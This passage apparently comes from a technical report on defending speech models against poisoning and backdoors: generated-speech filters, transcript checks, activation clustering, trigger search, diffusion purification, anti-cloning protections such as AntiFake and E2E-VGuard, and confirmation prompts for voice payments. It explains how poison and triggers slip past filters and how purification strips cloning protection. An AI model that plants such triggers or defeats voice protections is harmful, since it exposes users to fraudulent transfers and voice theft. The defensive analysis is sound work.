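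Generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, but a dataset built from music that people chose for themselves would still contain some. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists.

The evidence for speech is thinner. *The Rise of AI Synthetic Content in Global Podcast Feeds* reports that over 24 hours in April 2026, the Podcast Index flagged about 45.7% of new podcast feeds as potentially AI-made and counted 44.6% as legitimate human shows. These figures are shares of new feeds, not of hours of speech, and some of the flags may be wrong. Some AI-made episodes can be recognized without a detector. Podnews' *A podcast listener drowning in a sea of AI-generated shows* describes a Spanish-language episode that ends with the English words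 "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that".

### Screening the clips

Developers already filter out generated speech to improve data quality. *Whilter* (2025) notes that speech collections gathered from the web typically contain generated speech, and uses Whisper's encoder to flag it along with music, noise and unwanted languages. *PilotTTS* (2026) runs a synthetic-speech detector over crawled audio but keeps the rejected clips with their quality tags, which is sensible because the developer can recheck them when a better detector appears.

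A filter that removes synthetic speech can catch poison made by cloning or voice conversion. It will miss real speech that an attacker has slowed down, and real recordings of sad people filed under the wrong name. It also removes a lot of harmless material. Saygili and colleagues trained Alania-2 on 16,423 hours of synthetic speech and 1,772 hours of real speech, so a perfect filter would have removed 90% of their data. *VoxTubeS* (2026) uses synthetic speech so that researchers can share a speech collection without exposing the original speakers' voices.

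Suppose that half of 100,000 clips are generated and that 500 of the generated ones are poisoned. A detector of generated audio that misclassifies 5% of generated clips and 5% of real ones would flag 50,000 clips. Nearly all of them would be generated, but only 475, or less than 1%, would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged clips would leave 25 poisoned ones among 50,000, a rate of 0.05%, which is probably too low for most of the attacks described earlier. It would also remove half the dataset, and the attacker could choose a generator that the detector misses.

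Checking transcripts discards much less data. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) transcribes every clip with Whisper-small, computes the word error rate against the existing text, and drops roughly the worst 15% of clips. Saygili and colleagues removed 42,186 segments because their own recogniser's output did not match the YouTube caption. These checks were meant to improve data quality, but they would also catch a clip of "right" labelled "left", or ordinary speech with the transcript "I am hacked".

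The check misses small changes. If a 20-word transcript is missing a "not", the word error rate is only 5%, and the clip passes. A developer should therefore compare negations, numbers and names separately. The second recogniser must be independent of whatever produced the transcripts, since two copies of one model will make the same mistake. The check doesn't work when the label is a speaker or an emotion, because there is no transcript to compare.

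For those datasets, it helps to look for one voice or sound tied to one label. The developer groups clips by speaker embedding and counts the labels in each group. This is feasible for large datasets, as Saygili and colleagues sorted 598,213 segments into 19,969 groups by voice. In a set of ten spoken commands, a voice with 200 clips all labelled "left" is worth listening to. In speaker identification, each label should have one voice, so the warning sign is a name with two clearly different voices. Comparing average tempo, pitch and loudness across labels can help find triggers that aren't voices. Small differences will get lost in ordinary variation, and an attacker can spread the pattern out by using several triggers.

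Activation clustering uses a model's internal activations to find poisoned clips. The developer trains a classifier on the suspect data, then records its activations for each clip, the list of numbers it produces just before choosing a label. The developer then splits the clips under each label into two groups by how similar their activations are. For the label "left", for example, the model has learned to recognise genuine clips by the word and poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two kinds tend to fall into different groups.

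A common rule is to treat the smaller group as the poison, but this fails when poisoned clips outnumber the real ones under a label. If 202 poisoned "left" clips are added to 20,000 clips of ten equally common commands, they make up 9% of that label. If they are added under one speaker's name in a set of 1,000 speakers with 20 clips each, they make up 91%, and deleting the smaller group would remove the real speaker and keep the poison. Labels can also split for harmless reasons, such as the use of two microphones, so somebody should listen to samples from both groups. Poison with correct labels is harder to separate, because the model can also recognise those clips by the word.

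| Check | Poison it can find | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for generated speech | Cloned or converted clips from familiar generators | New generators, tempo changes, tones, real recordings with false labels |
| Independent recogniser | False transcripts and mislabelled commands | One changed word, false speaker or emotion labels, correct labels |
| Voice or sound tied to a label | Many clips that share one trigger | Several triggers, small changes |
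| Activation clustering | Triggers the model has learned to treat separately | Correct labels, and transcripts that are all different |

### Train a comparison model on trusted data

The poisoned clips in a training set contain the trigger, so a developer has examples of it without knowing what it is. A second model, trained only on recordings the developer trusts, has not learned to link the trigger to the false label. It will usually label a poisoned clip by its real content, which contradicts the false label.

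Suppose this model is 95% accurate and the developer runs it on 20,000 commands plus the 202 poisoned clips. Ordinary error makes its output differ from the label on about 1,000 clips, or roughly 100 for each of the ten commands. For "left", the count is about 300 because it also includes nearly all the poisoned clips. A single mismatch doesn't prove that a clip is poisoned, but the excess shows the developer which command's clips to check by ear.

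This works best when labels are false and the trusted set resembles the rest of the data. If the trusted recordings are all studio speech, the model will also disagree with correct labels on noisy phone calls, and those errors may hide the excess caused by false labels. A developer without a large trusted set can retrain with one source left out at a time and see whether a strange behaviour disappears. That takes more computing time, and testing has to find the behaviour first.

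### Testing and repairing the finished model

Anyone who buys a model instead of training it can't inspect the data, and has to look for faults in the model itself. A trigger search tries to reconstruct the attacker's sound. For each label $y'$, the tester looks for one quiet addition $\delta$ that sends many different clean clips $x_i$ to that label:

$$\min_\delta \; \sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta),\, y') + \lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

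A loud enough added sound can make any classifier output a chosen label. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label, so a much quieter sound can be enough for that label. If the quietest sound that works is 15 dB below the speech for nine labels but 35 dB below it for "left", then "left" is suspicious.

This search will usually miss triggers that change the voice or slow the speech, because no single added sound has those effects. The tester can look for them by playing clean clips at different tempos and pitches and in different converted voices, and checking whether any setting puts an unusual share of the clips under one label. The speed trigger in *Speed Master* slowed clips to 0.8 times their normal speed, so a sweep from 0.7 to 1.3 should find it. A speech recogniser has too many possible outputs to try one by one, so it makes more sense to run speech from many people through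 it, including those an attacker would most want to target, and look for phrases that recur in its transcripts of unrelated recordings.

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. In their watermark study, Chen and colleagues ranked the model's channels (groups of related weights) by size and removed the smallest. The watermark backdoor still worked in around 70% of cases, while the success rates of the older triggers fell below 5%. Their pruning results don't include accuracy on clean audio, which matters because removing enough of any network stops the backdoor by breaking the model. Strong backdoors in *EmoBack* also survived pruning, keeping about half their effect.

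Fine-tuning on trusted recordings does not always remove a backdoor. It removed the speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper but not reliably from Qwen, and it barely weakened the voice-conversion backdoor in speaker identification. This is probably because training corrects only the behaviour that the data brings out, so fine-tuning does little to remove a trigger if nothing in the trusted set resembles it. The set should therefore contain many voices, tempos and moods, and some generated speech, all with correct labels. A developer who still has the training data is better off deleting the poisoned examples and training again.

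### Drowning a disturbance in noise

The checks above address poisoned training data. Against an adversarial recording, a defender can try to clean the audio before the target model receives it. Diffusion purification does this by partial noising, the operation described earlier for editing. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's disturbance while leaving the speech clear enough for a diffusion model to restore. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary speech, so it should not restore the disturbance.

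The amount of noise is the main decision. In the notation used earlier, the recording keeps the weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noise gets $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Take a disturbance 27 dB below the speech, and scale the speech and the noise to equal energy before mixing:

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Speech above the noise | Noise above the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 dB | 7 dB |
| 0.90 | 9.5 dB | 17.5 dB |
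| 0.50 | 0 dB | 27 dB |

The last two columns always add up to 27 dB, so burying the disturbance one decibel deeper in noise also reduces the speech's margin over the noise by one decibel. The noise covers quiet sounds first. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.90$, a consonant 15 dB softer than the average is already 5.5 dB below the noise, and the model has to reconstruct it from the surrounding audio. It may produce a different consonant, or one that sounds more like an average speaker than the actual speaker. A louder disturbance makes it harder to choose a noise level, because the two margins add up to only 13 dB if the disturbance is 13 dB below the speech.

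### Recordings that resist cloning

The most thorough measurements of purification come from cases where the attacker, rather than the defender, cleans the audio. People who publish recordings sometimes alter them to stop others from cloning the voice or training a music model on them, and the attacker tries to remove the alterations.

AntiFake adds a disturbance that makes a cloning model's speaker encoder produce the embedding of a different person. It targets several encoders at once, in the hope that the change will also work on unfamiliar cloners. This is an adversarial example against the cloner. HarmonyCloak, which protects music, is closer to poisoning, because it acts on training. It uses error-minimising noise, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, identify as the first notable method for making data unlearnable. The protector picks noise that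 makes the training loss small:

$$\min_\theta \min_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta))$$

This is the reverse of an untargeted attack. The noise makes each piece easy to fit, so the model learns the noise and little from the music. There is no trigger, and the aim is to make the recordings useless for training.

New Atlas reports that HarmonyCloak's creators argue that the noise differs for every song, so undoing it would require the parameters for each track. They accept that this is possible but expect it to be hard in bulk. The argument is reasonable if someone tries to subtract the exact noise, but weaker if they use purification, which applies the same procedure to every song and needs no parameters. Li and colleagues also warn that adversarial training, in which a developer trains on deliberately disturbed data, can weaken this kind of protection. The measurements below are all for speech,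 so music would need its own purification tests.

*E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a newer situation, in which the cloner has only audio and transcribes it with a speech recogniser. The method adds a disturbance to the audio that pushes the voice embedding away from the real speaker and makes the recogniser write a false but readable sentence. A model fine-tuned on pairs of this audio and the false transcripts learns the wrong connection between text and sound. Another term in the search keeps the disturbance under the masking threshold where possible.

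Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on protected speech. With the version of the protection that steers towards no particular voice, the clones' similarity to the real speaker fell from 0.64–0.73 to 0.08–0.16, and their word error rate rose from at most 7.8% to 22–96%. Average similarity also fell on three commercial services, from 0.689 to 0.203, which is good evidence that the protection works on unfamiliar systems. The version that steers towards a chosen voice disrupted the words more on average, but four of its six similarity scores stayed above 0.25, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use for a match.

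The protection is probably easy to hear, since protected recordings scored 1.9 to 2.3 on PESQ and an unaltered recording scores about 4.5. Zhang and colleagues call the change imperceptible, but explain that they mean the recording remains usable, not that it sounds the same. Protecting a clip took more than 90 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

The disturbance still worked after protected speech was played through a laptop and recorded on phones a metre away. Clones of that speech had a similarity of 0.068, compared with 0.485 for clones of unprotected speech recorded after playback. MP3 compression also left the disturbance mostly intact. *SceneGuard* (2025) argues that imperceptible disturbances are fragile because compression and noise reduction target the quiet and high-frequency parts of the sound that contain them. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings may both be right,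 because a disturbance with a PESQ score near 2 is hardly imperceptible. *SceneGuard* itself uses audible background noise that suits the scene.

Noise reduction weakened the protection more. Two denoisers, neither of them a diffusion purifier, left average similarities of 0.238 and 0.252, still far below the unprotected level. Zhang and colleagues count this as continued protection, but both averages are almost exactly at their 0.25 threshold, so many individual clones probably passed it.

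### Whether the protection survives purification

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested purification on three protections and six cloning models. They began with 739 clones that fooled at least one of two speaker verifiers when nobody had protected the recordings. They then made the clones again from protected recordings, with and without cleaning. WaveGuard uses simple signal processing, and AudioPure is a diffusion purifier. PhonePuRe, their own method, follows diffusion with a second model that knows which speech sound belongs at each moment and restores some of the lost detail. Each cell gives the share of clones that the two verifiers accepted:

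| Protection | No cleaning | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15%, 16% | 16%, 11% | 40%, 45% | 66%, 76% |
| AttackVC | 11%, 11% | 32%, 22% | 73%, 78% | 75%, 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4%, 4% | 26%, 13% | 66%, 71% | 72%, 83% |

Diffusion purification removes much of the protection, and the second stage removes more. AntiFake held up best, probably in part because its disturbance is strong. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 12.8 dB below the speech, which makes it hard to remove without damaging the speech. But AntiFake was weaker than its average suggests against cloners it wasn't designed for. On two of them, the verifiers accepted 33% to 46% of clones before any cleaning, compared with at most 6% on the other four.

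Cleaning also damages the audio. Fan and colleagues describe AudioPure's output as muffled, with noticeable artefacts, and found that different speakers moved closer together in the cloners' embedding space. With another purifier, DualPure, clones from cleaned AntiFake recordings passed only 1% of the time, compared with 4% for clones from uncleaned ones. Adding diffusion steps improved results at first and then made them worse, and weaker disturbances generally needed fewer steps. A bank that purified calls before verifying the speaker could reject more customers and perhaps mistake more of them for one another. It should measure both kinds of error on clean calls first.

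Fan and colleagues also tested a protector who knows the audio will be purified. Ideally, the protector would calculate how each change to the recording affects the clone after purification, but the many diffusion steps make that calculation unstable and require a lot of computation. They used two shortcuts. The first runs the full purifier forwards but treats it as if it did nothing when working out how to change the audio, and averages over up to 15 random runs. The second calculates the gradient through the first stage only. Against PhonePuRe, more than 80% of clones still passed one verifier when the protector used the first shortcut with 15 runs, compared with 94% when the protector didn't account for purification.

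This result is encouraging for purification, but it covers only one protection, AttackVC, against one cloner, and AttackVC was already the easiest to remove. Both shortcuts are approximations, so a protector with a better calculation might do more. Attacking a speech recogniser is also a different task, because a protector has to spoil a voice, while an attacker may need to change only one word. A purifier that blurs consonants could even help the attacker. A defender who plans to purify input to a recogniser should test the purifier against an attacker who optimises through it, and compare word error rates on clean speech with and without purification.

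These protections will stop a casual cloner, but people who publish their voice shouldn't rely on them to stop a determined one. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) continues the work with a hard limit on the disturbance at each frequency, instead of a penalty for exceeding it. If a dataset developer finds protected recordings, it is better to delete them than to purify them, because the owner has made it fairly clear that they don't want anyone to train on the recordings.

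### Limit what a spoken command can do

Purification is unlikely to remove a trigger that is a natural voice or a manner of speaking, because the diffusion model restores whatever is probable in ordinary speech, including a real person's voice. A slow tempo also survives, because the timing of a sentence is part of its broad outline, which noise destroys last. Enough noise to erase the voice would also erase many of the words. Deliberately replacing the voice is a different defence, but in the worked case an attacker who had prepared for it got past it.

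The last defence therefore has to work even if the transcript is wrong. The system can play a song without confirmation, but before it makes a payment, messages a stranger or unlocks a door, it should ask the user to confirm through a channel that bypasses the speech model, such as a prompt on their phone. The prompt should show the action, including the payee and amount for a payment, because the user may never have seen the transcript.

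People do approve prompts without reading them. In the worked case, about 77% of the target's utterances led to a transfer with the most compliant agent. If the user carelessly approves one false request in twenty, the rate falls to about 4% per utterance. If each approval is independent, the chance of at least one transfer over 20 utterances is still about 54%. The system should therefore treat the first refused payment as an alarm, block further payments by voice, and keep the recording so that somebody can compare what the person said with what the model wrote.
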